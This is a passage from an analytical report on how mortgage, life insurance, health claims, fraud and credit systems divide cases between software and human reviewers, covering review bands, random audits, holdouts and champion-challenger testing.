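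Until November 2025, DU required a minimum credit score of 620, or an average of 620 when several people applied together. Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025) replaced this with a minimum based on DU's own evaluation of the borrower's credit history. In Fannie Mae's *Desktop Underwriter Credit Risk Assessment Updates*, the company explains that the old score only determined whether a borrower could be assessed, and predicts a "negligible" effect on the number of Approve/Eligible recommendations. Freddie Mac had already made a similar change, according to Sichelman, in *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff*. (The FHA had moved in the other direction in 2019, when it sent more loans to manual underwriting, as a later section describes.)

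Fannie Mae has replaced a fixed, public rule with a cutoff inside a model it does not publish. Applicants with a credit score of 612 used to know why they had failed. They now have a chance of approval, but if DU refers them, it will be harder to tell how close they came to being approved.

The change did not extend to human underwriters. Fannie Mae's *General Requirements for Credit Scores* (2026) still sets a minimum score for manually underwritten loans of 620 at a fixed rate and 640 at an adjustable rate, with exceptions such as borrowers who have no score. DU can therefore approve a borrower with a score of 600, but if it returns Refer with Caution, an underwriter generally cannot approve the loan for sale to Fannie Mae. Here underwriters have less latitude than the software, although people usually take over difficult cases because they have more.

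The companies have also begun to accept a second brand of credit score, VantageScore 4.0, alongside the traditional FICO score. About 50 lenders used it in a pilot that began in May 2026, and it appeared in more than 9% of the mortgages the two companies securitized through August, according to The Mortgage Reports' *Fannie & Freddie Now Accept VantageScore From Any Lender*. Fannie Mae opened it to all lenders in September, according to its *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026).

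DU's recommendation does not depend on which score the lender uses, so the new option matters mainly for lenders' overlays, loan pricing and manual underwriting. The Mortgage Reports gives the example of a borrower with a FICO score of 612 and a VantageScore of 628. If DU refers this borrower, the FICO score is too low for a manually underwritten fixed-rate loan, but the VantageScore, which Fannie Mae extended to manual underwriting in November 2026, is high enough. A lender that checked both scores and used the higher one would in effect lower the cutoff without changing the published number.

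Other changes make manual underwriting less attractive to lenders. Since November 2025, lenders have had additional protection from liability on some Approve/Eligible loans if the borrower concealed a non-mortgage debt. Loans that DU refers do not qualify, so the difference in liability between the two routes has grown.

Fannie Mae still buys manually underwritten loans. According to its *Selling Policy Communications*, revised requirements will apply to those sold to it from February 22, 2027. The revision will put all the manual underwriting rules in a single table and align the minimum scores for fixed- and adjustable-rate loans. Simpler rules may persuade some lenders to keep underwriting manually, but they do not change who pays for the underwriter or who is liable for the loan.

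## Referred applications and pended claims in insurance

When a life insurer refers an applicant for review, it often collects new evidence, such as a blood sample, whereas a mortgage underwriter usually goes back to documents the lender already has. Health insurers also hold claims for review, but often because the form is incomplete. Life and health insurers discover their mistakes at very different speeds, which affects how many cases each should review.

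### How accelerated underwriting sorts applicants

Life insurers traditionally require a physical exam and samples of blood, urine and saliva, and can take months to issue a policy, according to *Accelerated Underwriting*, a page from the NAIC, the association of US insurance regulators. In *accelerated underwriting*, the insurer waives the exam and samples for applicants whose existing records look good enough.

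Suppose a 42-year-old applies for a 20-year, $500,000 life insurance policy. The insurer first checks the product, her age and the sum insured. The *2022 Accelerated Underwriting Practices Survey Report* (Klein and Li, 2023), a survey of 24 US insurers for the Society of Actuaries, found that the most common limits were ages 18 to 60 and sums from $100,000 to $1 million. Some insurers set lower maximums for older applicants, such as $3 million up to age 50 and $1 million from 51 to 60. This applicant is within the usual limits, but at 62 she would have needed a medical exam at most of these companies, however healthy she was.

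The insurer then collects her prescription history, her driving record and her file at MIB, a database through which insurers share information from earlier applications. Rules or a predictive model combine these with her answers on the application. A prescription for a heart drug or a score on the wrong side of the cutoff might trigger a referral. Most programs are meant for low-risk applicants. Of the 24 insurers, 23 offered their best nonsmoker rate through accelerated underwriting, and only five offered a rate for nonsmokers with worse than standard risk.

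Accelerated underwriting is not necessarily automated, because an underwriter may still read the records and decide. The *Individual Life Accelerated Underwriting Survey* (2024), by the reinsurer Gen Re, covers 38 insurers and gives enough averages to estimate what happens to 1,000 applications.

| Route | Applications |
|---|---|
| Outside the limits, so full underwriting | 430 |
| Software approves | 80 |
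| Software declines | 9 |
| Automated route, but incomplete, withdrawn, postponed or pending | 8 |
| Underwriter approves from the records | 203 |
| Underwriter declines from the records | 38 |
| Underwriter needs more records, such as a doctor's notes | 47 |
| Underwriter sends the applicant to full underwriting | 185 |

Underwriters approve about two and a half times as many applicants from the records as the software does. The insurer decides separately whether the records are sufficient and who should read them. Most of the savings so far have come from skipping the exam.

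The 430 applications in the first row are exceptions because of a fixed rule, so only higher limits would reduce their number. Some programs have no full underwriting to fall back on and automatically decline anyone who does not meet their requirements. Lenders that do no manual underwriting likewise, in effect, refuse anyone who fails the software's test.

### How many applications the software decides alone

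Surveys by two reinsurers give more recent figures. Gen Re's *Individual Life Next Gen Underwriting Survey* (2025) covers 30 insurers' applications from 2024, and Munich Re's *2024 AUW Survey Results* covers 27 insurers in fall 2024. The last column below converts each survey's figure to a share of all applications.

| Survey | Reported share without an underwriter | Share of all applications |
|---|---|---|
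| Klein and Li, 2021 applications | 18% of eligible applications | about 10% |
| Gen Re, 2024 survey | 17% of eligible applications | about 10% |
| Gen Re, 2025 survey | 12% of all applications | 12% |
| Munich Re, 2024 survey | 11% on average | 11% at most |

The 12% figure covers applications eligible for the automated route, some of which may not finish there. Munich Re does not make clear whether its 11% is a share of all applications or only of eligible ones. Some insurers took part in more than one survey, and Klein and Li's averages weight small and large insurers equally. Even so, the surveys all suggest an automation rate of around one in ten.

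Exam waivers grew much faster. Klein and Li found that the average share of applications eligible for accelerated underwriting rose from 51% in 2019 to an expected 59% in 2022, while the share of eligible applicants who qualified to skip the exam rose from 32% to 46%. Multiplying these averages gives the share of all applications that qualified for a waiver, which rose from about 16% to 27%. Many insurers relaxed their limits during the COVID-19 pandemic, when exams were hard to arrange.

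That growth may have stopped. Munich Re reports that acceleration rates were about the same in 2024 as in 2020, even after allowing for changes in which insurers took part. Its 2022 survey had found a big jump, according to the Society of Actuaries' *A Decade into Accelerated Underwriting*, so the rate may have risen and fallen back. Munich Re offers three possible reasons for the plateau: insurers opened their programs to larger policies, which have lower acceleration rates; some limited approvals to control misrepresentation; and new sources of medical data revealed conditions that older ones had missed.

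The last reason means that better software may not reduce human review. A model with only prescription records might approve with high confidence an applicant whose medical claims show an unexplained heart test. A model with both sources would correctly refer her for review, so the improvement would raise the review rate.

Insurers nevertheless told Munich Re that they expected software to underwrite 49% of their total life business on its own by 2030. If only 59% of applications are eligible, the software would have to decide more than four in five of those, so the forecast probably requires higher limits as well as better models. Some respondents expected a shortage of underwriters to increase automation, which is a reason to automate even if underwriters are still useful.

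In a March 2026 poll of more than 100 underwriting and insurance executives, described by Mixides (2026), nearly 45% said AI was already part of daily work. But the AI may only be helping underwriters read files, which would leave the automation rate unchanged.

### Why a health claim pends

A health claim is usually a bill from a doctor or hospital, and the insurer must decide whether to pay it and how much. Claims software runs each bill through a series of automated checks called *edits*. Insurers arrange them differently, and some look for duplicates earlier, but a bill for a knee scan might go through them in this order:

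1. Eligibility: was the patient covered on the day of the scan? The claim may pend if the name and membership number don't match.
2. Coding: are the diagnosis and procedure codes valid, and do they fit together? Software can deny a claim with an invalid code, while an unusual combination may pend.
3. Duplicates: has the insurer already received this bill? Software can deny an exact copy. A near match may pend, because a second scan on the same day could be genuine.
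4. Price: what does the insurer's contract with the hospital allow? The claim may pend if the contract lists no price or the bill is unusually large.
5. Medical necessity: did the patient need the scan, and did the insurer approve it in advance if its rules required that? The claim may pend if the approval isn't on file or a clinician has to read the records.

Most of these pends do not require a difficult judgment. Someone has to supply information that a better predictive model would not provide, such as a corrected membership number, an approval or a price missing from a contract file. The answer is then often obvious.

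Statistics on denials give indirect support for this. In plans sold on HealthCare.gov, insurers attributed 25% of in-network denials in 2024 to administrative reasons, 9% to a missing authorization or referral, and only 5% to medical necessity, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. The Massachusetts Health Policy Commission describes administrative denials as largely the result of errors in submission, with no clinical decision involved. But a denial is not a pend. Software can deny a claim that never pended, and an insurer may pay a pended claim in full. (Public disputes over algorithmic denials mostly concern medical necessity, and the laws that require a clinician to review some denials belong to a later section.)

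Insurers can also differ in whether they deny a claim for missing information. The Louisiana Department of Health's *Appendix VIII Denied Claims, July 1, 2016* counts emergency-service claims that the state's Medicaid plans denied over a year. The plans denied 24,380 claims because an attachment or other document was needed. One plan accounted for 18,379 of these and another for three. The plans probably had different rules or recorded their reasons differently, since differences in size could hardly explain such a gap.

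The software company HealthEdge reports in *How Improving Auto-Adjudication Rates Can Enhance Health Plan Performance* that one customer reduced its authorization-related pends by 56% after improving how its system matched claims to approvals. This is a vendor's account of a single customer, but it illustrates how an insurer can shrink a queue without changing any cutoff.

### What the automatic-adjudication rate counts

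The best-known figures on automatic claims decisions come from a survey by the trade association America's Health Insurance Plans (AHIP). Insurers decided 37% of claims automatically in 2002, 75% in 2009 and 79% in 2011, according to Managed Healthcare Executive. Fierce Healthcare's *Electronic claims offer faster receipt, processing*, which cites the same survey of more than 453 million claims, reports that the share of claims arriving electronically rose from 44% to 94% between 2002 and 2011. Cleaner data entry may therefore explain much of the increase in automatic decisions. The figures are also too old to show what today's software can do.

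Pended claims were only part of the remaining 21%. In 2011, an automatically decided claim cost $0.99 to process, a pended one cost $3.99, and the average was $1.36. If every claim that wasn't pended cost at least $0.99, pended claims made up at most about 12% of the total. The rest of the 21% presumably needed some manual work, such as typing in a paper form, but weren't held for review.

*Claims Auto-Adjudication Rate*, by OpsDog, which sells business benchmarks, gives a typical definition of the rate. It divides the number of medical claims processed automatically, including denials, by the total number the insurer received and processed. NADP's *Claims Metrics 2025* (2025), a questionnaire for dental insurers, asks for separate rates for electronic, scanned and manually keyed claims. Separate rates are more useful than an overall rate, which can rise simply because fewer dentists send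 paper claims.

When automatic denials count as automated decisions, an insurer can raise the share of claims it decides without a person by denying claims it would otherwise pend. Suppose it receives 1,000 claims, decides 850 automatically and pends 150, of which 100 lack a document. Its rate is 85%. If it denies those 100 automatically instead, and providers resubmit 80 with the document, the software can pay those too. The insurer has now processed 1,080 claims and decided 1,030 without a person, a rate of 95%. Providers have taken over some of its work, and 20 claims remain unpaid because nobody resubmitted them.

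A payment statistic can also omit those 20 claims. The Illinois Department of Healthcare and Family Services reports that Medicaid plans paid almost 98% of hospital claims on the first submission in the last quarter of 2024, but that figure includes only claims the plans eventually paid.

### How quickly the errors come to light

A hospital has a reason to complain within weeks if a health insurer wrongly denies its bill, but it may say nothing if the insurer pays too much. In card fraud screening, a wrongly approved payment is more likely to draw a complaint than a wrongly declined one.

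The threshold for pending a claim should depend on whether the possible error is a wrongful denial or an overpayment. At AHIP's 2011 prices, a pend adds about $3 to the cost of a claim. If a wrongful denial led only to $4 of rework, and reviewers always caught it, pending a claim would save the insurer money only when the chance of an error was above 75%. This calculation leaves out patients who delay treatment or pay a bill they don't owe. For a $5,000 overpayment that nobody would report, the insurer should pend a claim even if the chance of an error is only 0.06%. Fast feedback supports a narrow review band only for errors that someone has a reason to report and that the insurer can correct cheaply.

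A life insurer quickly learns when an exam was unnecessary, because the results come back clean. If it wrongly waives an exam, it may find out only when the customer dies. Even then, one death proves little, because people with clean records die too, so the insurer has to look at the number of deaths across a group. Insurers compare the deaths they expect among customers who skipped the exam with the deaths they expect among fully underwritten customers, and call the excess *mortality slippage*.

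Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting* puts slippage at 10% to 15% on average. To confirm a 10% excess from actual deaths, an insurer would need about 400 expected deaths, so that the excess would be 40, twice the typical chance variation of 20. At one expected death per 1,000 customers a year, that takes four years with 100,000 policies and 40 years with 10,000.

Insurers therefore rely on random holdouts and post-issue audits, which check samples of applicants and are described in a later section. These methods also give different estimates. In Klein and Li's survey, insurers' holdout findings implied average slippage of 17% in 2022, while their audit findings implied 9%, though different numbers of companies answered the two questions.

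An insurer also can't easily correct its mistakes. All the companies that answered Klein and Li's question said they would cancel a policy if the applicant had materially misrepresented the facts, but that doesn't help when the applicant was honest and the software missed a condition. Much more money is also at stake than in most health claims. The average policy sold by the insurers in Gen Re's 2025 survey was worth about $418,000. By the same formula as in fraud, large and irreversible losses justify a lower cutoff for referral.

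The delay itself has a different effect. Suppose a medical exam costs $100 and always finds the condition in question, and missing it adds an average of $5,000 in death claims. The insurer should then require an exam when an applicant's risk of having the condition is above 2%. For applicants with a certain prescription, the insurer thinks there is a 75% chance that the risk is 1% and a 25% chance that it is 4%. The average risk is 1.75%, so waiving the exam costs an average of $87.50 per applicant, which is $12.50 less than requiring it.

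But if the insurer waives every exam, it may not learn the true risk for decades. If it examines the first 500 applicants, it will find about five cases if the risk is 1% or about 20 if it is 4%, enough to tell the two possibilities apart. On average, those exams cost $6,250 more than waiving them. If the risk is 4%, examining the next 9,500 applicants saves $950,000, and a one-in-four chance of that saving is worth about $237,500. In health claims, the insurer could often approve the first 500 cases and learn nearly as much from the complaints, provided people report that kind of error.

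Slow feedback is therefore a good reason to set a wide band when a program starts or changes, and to keep checking a sample permanently. It is a weaker reason to keep examining everyone in the band, especially since exams can drive customers away. Gen Re found that decisions took an average of 28 days with full underwriting and nine with accelerated underwriting. Customers took up 63% of policies approved after full underwriting and 86% of those approved automatically, although fully underwritten applicants probably also received worse offers.

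Life insurers have raised their limits for accelerated underwriting without waiting for death claims to show how well it works. The average maximum coverage rose from about $800,000 in the Society of Actuaries' 2019 survey to $2.1 million in 2022, and Munich Re's survey put it at $2.5 million in 2024. Slippage is generally lower on larger policies, which Munich Re attributes partly to stricter requirements and human review. If so, the good results on large policies so far are not evidence that insurers could do without underwriters.

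## Random audits of cases the system decided alone

Like life insurers, other organizations that let software decide cases alone need to keep checking a sample of routine cases. Otherwise, reviewers see only the cases in the review band, and errors outside it can go unnoticed.

### Outcomes that the decision hides

When a fraud system blocks a $300 payment, the firm's records show a blocked payment and no chargeback, whether the system stopped a thief or a cardholder buying a present while travelling.

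This is the selective labels problem from the first section. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases them, so nobody can check an algorithm's prediction about a defendant the judge jailed. The paper proposes a partial solution called *contraction*, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. The algorithm picks defendants to detain from among those a lenient judge released, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. Researchers can then compare the algorithm with the stricter judge on how many released defendants failed to return. Contraction doesn't work if one program blocks every payment scored above 0.90, because no lenient decision-maker has let some of those payments through.

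Other statistical corrections assume that every case had some chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that this is rarely reasonable, because the cases that experts find easiest to refuse never get one. With a fixed cutoff, the chance is exactly zero for the cases it excludes. If the decision-maker used information that nobody recorded, the data may only narrow an algorithm's performance down to a range, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). A random audit avoids both problems because every case has a known chance of selection and nobody's judgment affects which ones are selected.

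Reviewing more cases inside the review band can't replace random audits. If reviewers find that 4% of payments scored 0.04 are fraudulent, that is good evidence that the scores are calibrated near the lower cutoff, but it doesn't show whether the model is scoring an unfamiliar kind of fraud at 0.001.

### Sampling with a known probability

System B in the first section approved 9,600 payments, including 96 frauds. If each of those payments has a 1% chance of an audit, each fraud the auditors find represents about 100 among the approved payments. This estimate is right on average but varies widely between batches. The auditors will find an average of about one fraud per batch, and 38% of the time they will find none. At System A, which approved only 10 frauds, they will find none 90% of the time. One batch is therefore not enough to tell the two systems apart reliably, but after 30 batches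 the auditors should have found about 29 frauds at B and three at A.

Cases can have different probabilities of being audited, provided the firm records them. A firm might audit a random 10% of payments over $1,000 and 1% of the rest, then count each error in the first group as 10 and each error in the second as 100. If auditors instead choose payments that look interesting, the firm can't treat the results as an error rate. Targeted audits may well catch more errors per hour, but they exaggerate how common errors are.

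### How many clean audits are enough

If the true error rate is a, the chance that n random audits all come back clean is (1 − a)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of a or more with confidence 1 − d, a firm needs enough audits to bring that chance down to d:

n = log(d) / log(1 − a), rounded up.

At 95% confidence, d is 0.05. The last column of the table assumes 1,000 automatic approvals a day and a 1% audit rate, which gives 10 audits a day.

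| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed | Days of auditing |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 15 |
| 1% | 299 | 30 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 300 |

The required number of audits is roughly three divided by the error rate, and it hardly depends on how many cases the software decides. A firm with 100,000 approvals a day could collect 2,995 audits in three days by auditing 1% of them. The rule applies separately to each kind of decision. If the software blocks only 10 payments a day, auditing 1% of them yields one audit every ten days, and collecting 149 would take about four years. Blocks therefore need a much higher audit rate than approvals.

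If auditors find one error, the rule no longer applies, and the firm needs 236 audits instead of 149 to support an error rate below 2%, or about 4,740 instead of 2,995 for 0.1%. Even a system with a true error rate of 1%, half the 2% limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 149 audits without an error. A firm should therefore plan for more audits than the minimum and set the number in advance. If it kept auditing until it found 149 cases in a row without an error, it would eventually succeed even if the system's error rate were 3%.

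### Evidence that goes out of date

Audits describe past decisions. A cardholder may take two months to dispute a charge, so the latest complete evidence is about payments from two months ago. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proves that such evidence alone can never guarantee today's error rate. Two worlds could have identical records up to now, including every score, audit and returned outcome, even if none of the payments approved today were fraudulent in one world and all of them were in the other. A rule that uses only the records would make the same decision in both worlds, so it can't be safe in both.

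The second world is far-fetched, but milder versions happen whenever thieves discover a type of purchase that the model scores as safe. To get any guarantee, a firm has to assume a limit on how fast the error rate can rise. Deng's version is

current error rate ≤ average error rate in the audited period + L × average age of the audits,

where L is the largest increase per day that the firm is willing to assume. For example, if the limit on errors is 2%, L is 0.05 percentage points a day and the audits are 15 days old on average, then 0.75 points of the limit go to possible change. The audits have to show that the error rate was at most 1.25%. A longer audit period gives a larger sample but also an older one.

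Deng builds a procedure on this assumption. A firm audits random cases, waits for their outcomes and calculates an upper bound on the error rate for each of up to 40 approval cutoffs and 40 blocking cutoffs. It then automates as many cases as the evidence supports and sends the rest to people. Testing many cutoffs every day makes it more likely that some will pass by luck, so the procedure requires more evidence for each one. By Deng's formula, with 40 cutoffs and 95% confidence overall, the number of clean audits required rises from 149 to 390 on the first day and 857 by the 112th.

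Deng tested the procedure on historical data on e-commerce payments, European card payments and bitcoin transactions. The outcomes were already known, so Deng simulated the audits by hiding the outcomes and revealing a random sample after a delay. No analysts took part. The results show how much automation the evidence could have supported, not what would happen in a working fraud team.

### Why the lowest workload lies in the middle

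Deng reports the total share of payments that people would examine at four audit rates, using the e-commerce data with outcomes arriving after three days. If M is the share that people decide and q is the audit rate, this total is M + q(1 − M), so the other columns can be calculated from it.

| Audit rate | Decided by people | Automated but audited | Total review rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23.2% | 3.8% | 27.0% |
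| 10% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 11.9% | 17.6% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 10.9% | 26.7% | 37.6% |

Raising the audit rate from 5% to 10% adds about five audits per 100 payments but produces enough evidence to remove more than eight payments from human review. Raising it from 10% to 20% adds nine audits and removes fewer than three more payments from review, because at 10% the evidence already supports most of the automation that the model's scores allow.

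Elsewhere, Deng gives 24.1% for this method at the 10% audit rate and 23.2% for another rule that ignores the age of the evidence, so the figures in the table may belong to that rule. Either number would be the lowest of the four. But the best audit rate depends on the data. With no delay, a 20% rate gave the lowest workload on the other two datasets.

The amount of human review can also vary widely around its average. On the European card data, the average review rate was 46%, but in more than one in 20 of the simulated hours people had to review everything. The share of payments automated ranged from about 33% to 96%, depending only on which payments the random audits selected. The test period contained only 211 frauds and the error limit was 0.1%, so a few unlucky audits make a large difference.

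On both payment datasets, the evidence did not support any automatic blocking, so every suspicious payment went to a person, as in the one-sided queue from the first section. The evidence supported some automatic blocks only on the bitcoin data, where far more of the labelled transactions are criminal.

The stability assumption matters more than any of these details. With L at zero, the procedure automated 84% of e-commerce payments. That share falls to 53% if the firm allows for a rise of 0.02 percentage points a day, and to 5% if it allows for 0.05 points. The firm can't determine the right value from the audits. Deng tried to estimate one from earlier data, but the audits were so sparse that the estimates came out at 8 to 16 times the error limit. In a simulation where the firm assumed half the true allowance, the procedure approved unsafe automation up to 61% of the time.

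Deng also specified a test in advance on synthetic bank-account applications, predicting that a large allowance for change (L) would send every case back to people. Instead, 99% of cases stayed automated, because the evidence was only one month old and left plenty of room below the limit. A firm therefore can't copy another's value of L and expect it to return cases to human review.

The guarantee covers the number of errors, not their size. In the European card data, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the payments approved. A firm worried about losses would need to audit large payments more heavily.

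### Letting suspicious payments through

To audit a blocked payment by its outcome, a firm has to let the payment go through. Michael Manapat, then a manager at Stripe, explained how to do this in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. In his made-up example, a system blocks payments that score above 50 but releases a random 5% of them. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, so the system releases 5,000, and 4,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 that scored above 50, so an estimated 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments score below 50 and go through as usual. The system therefore catches about 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, or 89%, and about one in five of its blocks is a mistake. The firm could not calculate either figure without releasing some of the payments that scored above 50.

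The releases also keep future models from getting worse. A new model trained only on payments that the old model allowed sees few of the frauds that the old model was good at catching. Manapat describes a retrained model that performed much worse than its predecessor for this reason. His remedy is to count each released payment 20 times in training. Engineers can also test any number of new models on the same released payments, whereas a live experiment compares only the models that are running.

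At $200 per fraud, as in the earlier examples, the 4,000 frauds released at a flat 5% rate cost $800,000. Manapat suggests giving the team a budget for deliberate losses, such as $10,000 a month, which would pay for 50 frauds. He would spend most of it near the cutoff, where the right decision is least certain, and release almost nothing with a score of 100.

If the system releases one in 10,000 payments that score 100, each released payment counts as 10,000 in the estimates. When Manapat's team tracked its results over a rolling 90-day window, the estimates jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left the window. Payments are also not independent, since a thief may try the same card ten times in a row, so Manapat recommends releasing or blocking a customer's whole checkout session together.

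Someone has to bear the losses. In Manapat's account of card fraud, the seller usually pays for a disputed charge, so a payment company that releases suspicious payments is experimenting with its customers' money unless it reimburses them. The cardholder has to notice the charge and dispute it. These harms seem acceptable for a few small card payments, but much less so for an instant transfer that empties a pensioner's account and that the bank can't reverse. (Lenders sometimes approve a few loans at random for similar reasons, which the next section covers.)

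### Random holdouts in life insurance

In a *random holdout*, a life insurer randomly picks an applicant who qualifies to skip the medical exam and puts them through full underwriting anyway. Because this happens before the insurer offers a policy, it can find applicants who are bad risks without insuring them. A *post-issue audit* comes after the decision and usually relies on a doctor's records.

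Gen Re found that 59% of insurers used holdouts in 2025, compared with 63% in its 2024 survey. Among insurers that could give an estimate, holdouts covered 9% of applications on average. SCOR, another reinsurer, puts the typical rate at 5% to 10%. Munich Re's *The New Paradigm for Risk Selection* describes 10% as common at launch, with later adjustments up or down. In Klein and Li's survey, the average fell from 8% of eligible applications in 2019 to 4% in 2022, mainly because one company made a large cut.

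The insurers in that survey expected full underwriting to confirm the original risk class for 71% of their 2022 holdouts. The table shows the average findings and the weights Klein and Li used to estimate extra deaths from them, where 1 means the expected number of deaths.

| Finding | Share of holdouts | Mortality weight | Effect on mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better class than assigned | 8% | 0.75 | −2 points |
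| Same class | 71% | 1 | 0 |
| Up to two classes worse | 13% | 1.25 | +3 points |
| More than two classes worse | 3% | 2 | +3 points |
| Undisclosed smoker | 3% | 2 | +3 points |
| Should have been declined or postponed | 2% | 6 | +10 points |

The total is the 17% mortality slippage from the previous section. More than half of it comes from the 2% of applicants whom the insurer should not have accepted. The weight of six is based on judgment rather than measurement.

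That makes the estimate imprecise for any one insurer. The small insurers in Gen Re's survey receive about 19,500 applications a year, of which 57% are eligible. A 5% holdout rate would give about 560 holdouts, including perhaps 11 people the insurer should have declined. With so few, the true share of such people could plausibly be from 1% to 3.5%, so this group alone might add 5 to 18 points to mortality. Small insurers could pool their audit results, as a reinsurer in effect does for them.

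The largest pooled study is Seeman and Herzog's *Accelerated Underwriting: Mortality Slippage Study and Monitoring Best Practices* (2024), which covers more than 33,000 audited applicants in 30 programs run by Munich Re's clients. Across holdouts and post-issue audits combined, 81% of applicants stayed in the same risk class. The implied slippage was 12% for holdouts and 15% for post-issue audits, the reverse of the pattern in Klein and Li's survey. Seeman and Herzog found this gap even within the same programs.

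An insurer that used only one of the two methods would miss some errors. Doctors' records can reveal serious past illnesses that a blood test misses, while the lab tests in a holdout routinely check for nicotine use, which a doctor may never have written down. Holdouts uncovered undisclosed tobacco use at one and a half times the rate of post-issue audits.

Applicants can also avoid a holdout by withdrawing, and about 10% do. Suppose an insurer selects 1,000 people and 100 withdraw. If it would have declined 18 of the 900 who remain, its audit shows a decline rate of 2%. If it would also have declined 20 of those who left, the rate for all 1,000 was 3.8%. Some people withdraw because they were hiding something and others just want to avoid a needle, but the insurer can't tell which. According to SCOR, agents dislike holdouts too, because they may have promised the customer a quick decision.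 But the chance of a test may make applicants more truthful, a benefit the audit results don't measure.

Most holdouts test only whether it was safe to skip the medical exam. Underwriters still make most accelerated decisions, so an insurer that wants to automate more of them would also need to have underwriters review a random sample of the cases that software decided alone, to check whether it was safe to decide them without an underwriter.

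### Closed mortgages and unflagged transactions

Mortgage lenders audit loans after closing by rechecking the documents behind the figures they entered. Fannie Mae has long let lenders choose between reviewing a random 10% of their loans and reviewing a statistically valid sample. Precision depends on the number of files reviewed, not the percentage. A lender that closes 200 loans a month would review 20 under the 10% rule. If all 20 were clean, the defect rate could still be as high as 14%. A lender that closes 20,000 a month would review 2,000, far more than it needs to rule out a defect rate of 2%.

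Such a sample can reveal that a loan officer kept changing the numbers until the software approved the loan. But it contains only loans that closed, so it can't show how many borrowers the lender wrongly refused. The lender would have to sample its refusals and underwrite them again to find those borrowers, but it still wouldn't learn whether they would have repaid.

Banks that look for money laundering sample transactions from just below their alert cutoffs, a practice called *below-the-line testing*. At the earlier figures of two hours per alert and five reports per 100 alerts, each report takes 40 hours of work. If analysts would report 2% of the transactions sampled just below the cutoff, lowering it would produce more reports, but each additional one would take 100 hours, and the bank has to decide whether they are worth that time. If 149 sampled transactions contain nothing suspicious,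 the rate is probably below 2%, but among 10,000 such transactions the bank could still have missed almost 200 that it should have reported.

A sample taken near the cutoff helps a bank decide where the cutoff should be. It won't reveal a laundering method that the software doesn't recognize and scores near zero, so some of the sample should come from the whole unflagged group.

An audit is also useless if the organization ignores its findings. Prosecutors in the U.S. Bancorp case said that the bank's own testing below its alert limits kept finding suspicious transactions, and that the bank responded by ending the tests.

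### When the auditor is wrong

The formulas above assume that an audit's result is correct. This is roughly true when a firm releases a payment and waits to see whether it is charged back, but most audits rely on a person's opinion, which is cheaper and less accurate.

For example, a firm might want to know what share of its blocks are mistakes, to within five percentage points. If the true share is 20%, the firm needs to check about 246 blocked payments. At $200 per fraud and $40 per false block, releasing them would cost about $37,000. Having a reviewer examine them at $4 each would cost less than $1,000. But if the reviewer recognizes 80% of frauds and 95% of legitimate payments, as in the earlier examples, the reviewer will call 35% of the blocks mistakes, because a fifth of the frauds will also be cleared. A firm that trusted this figure would loosen its blocking rule unnecessarily.

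A firm that knows the reviewer's catch rate s and pass rate t can correct the result:

true share of mistakes = (reported share − (1 − s)) / (s + t − 1).

Here that is (0.35 − 0.20) / 0.75, or 20%. The firm could estimate s and t by releasing a small number of the payments and comparing their outcomes with the reviewer's opinions. This would cost far less than releasing all 246.

Audits of approved payments have the opposite weakness: the auditor can miss frauds because they are so rare. An auditor who checks 2,995 payments to support an error rate below 0.1% is looking for at most about three frauds. Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of their targets at a much higher rate of one in a hundred. If the auditor also misses 30%, the firm needs 4,279 clean audits instead of 2,995. If the auditor misses nearly all the frauds, the audits will come back clean whatever the software does. The firm should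 therefore add known frauds to the audit sample and report how many the auditor caught alongside the number of clean results.

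## Testing a new cutoff against the current one in credit and collections

An audit can show that a lender's cutoff lets through too many bad loans, but not whether a different cutoff would earn more. To find out, lenders randomly assign customers to either their current rule, called the champion, or a new one, called the challenger, and compare the results.

### How a test runs

Suppose a lender makes personal loans to applicants with a credit score of at least 660 and wants to try a cutoff of 640. It can first apply the new cutoff to last year's applications, as the software vendor GDS Link recommends doing before any live test. This shows how many more applicants the lender would have approved, but not how many of them would have defaulted, because it has no repayment records for people it refused.

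The live test involves five decisions:

1. **Assignment.** Software assigns each applicant at random, and someone who applies twice gets the same rule both times. If staff chose who went to the challenger, they might send it the stronger applicants.
2. **Share.** The challenger usually gets a small share, here 10%, which limits the damage if it turns out badly.
3. **Outcome.** The lender compares profit per applicant, counting refusals as zero. Profit per loan would favor a rule that approved only a handful of excellent customers.
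4. **Waiting period.** The lender counts defaults within 12 months of each loan.
5. **Promotion.** The lender decides in advance what result would make the challenger the new champion. If it checked every month and switched the first time the challenger was ahead, it would often promote a worse rule by luck.

At 20,000 applications a month, the challenger gets 10,000 applicants in five months. The last of their loans needs another 12 months, so the result arrives 17 months after the test begins.

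### The default rate on the extra loans

In this example, a repaid loan earns $400 and a default costs $4,000. The table gives results per 10,000 applicants.

| | Cutoff 660 | Cutoff 640 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 6,000 | 6,500 | 500 |
| Defaults | 180 | 230 | 50 |
| Default rate | 3.0% | 3.5% | 10.0% on the extra loans |
| Earned on repaid loans | $2,328,000 | $2,508,000 | $180,000 |
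| Lost on defaults | $720,000 | $920,000 | $200,000 |
| Profit | $1,608,000 | $1,588,000 | −$20,000 |

A loan breaks even at a default rate of 400/4,400, or 9.1%. Lowering the cutoff adds 500 loans, and 10% of those default, so as a group they lose money. A manager who looked only at the challenger's average default rate of 3.5% would miss this and promote it, because that average is far below break-even.

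Even the 10% default rate is an average across scores from 640 to 659. If 20 of the 250 borrowers with scores from 650 to 659 default, the loans to that group earn $12,000 in total. If 30 of the 250 with scores from 640 to 649 default, the loans to that group lose $32,000. The lender should then lower the cutoff to 650 but no further.

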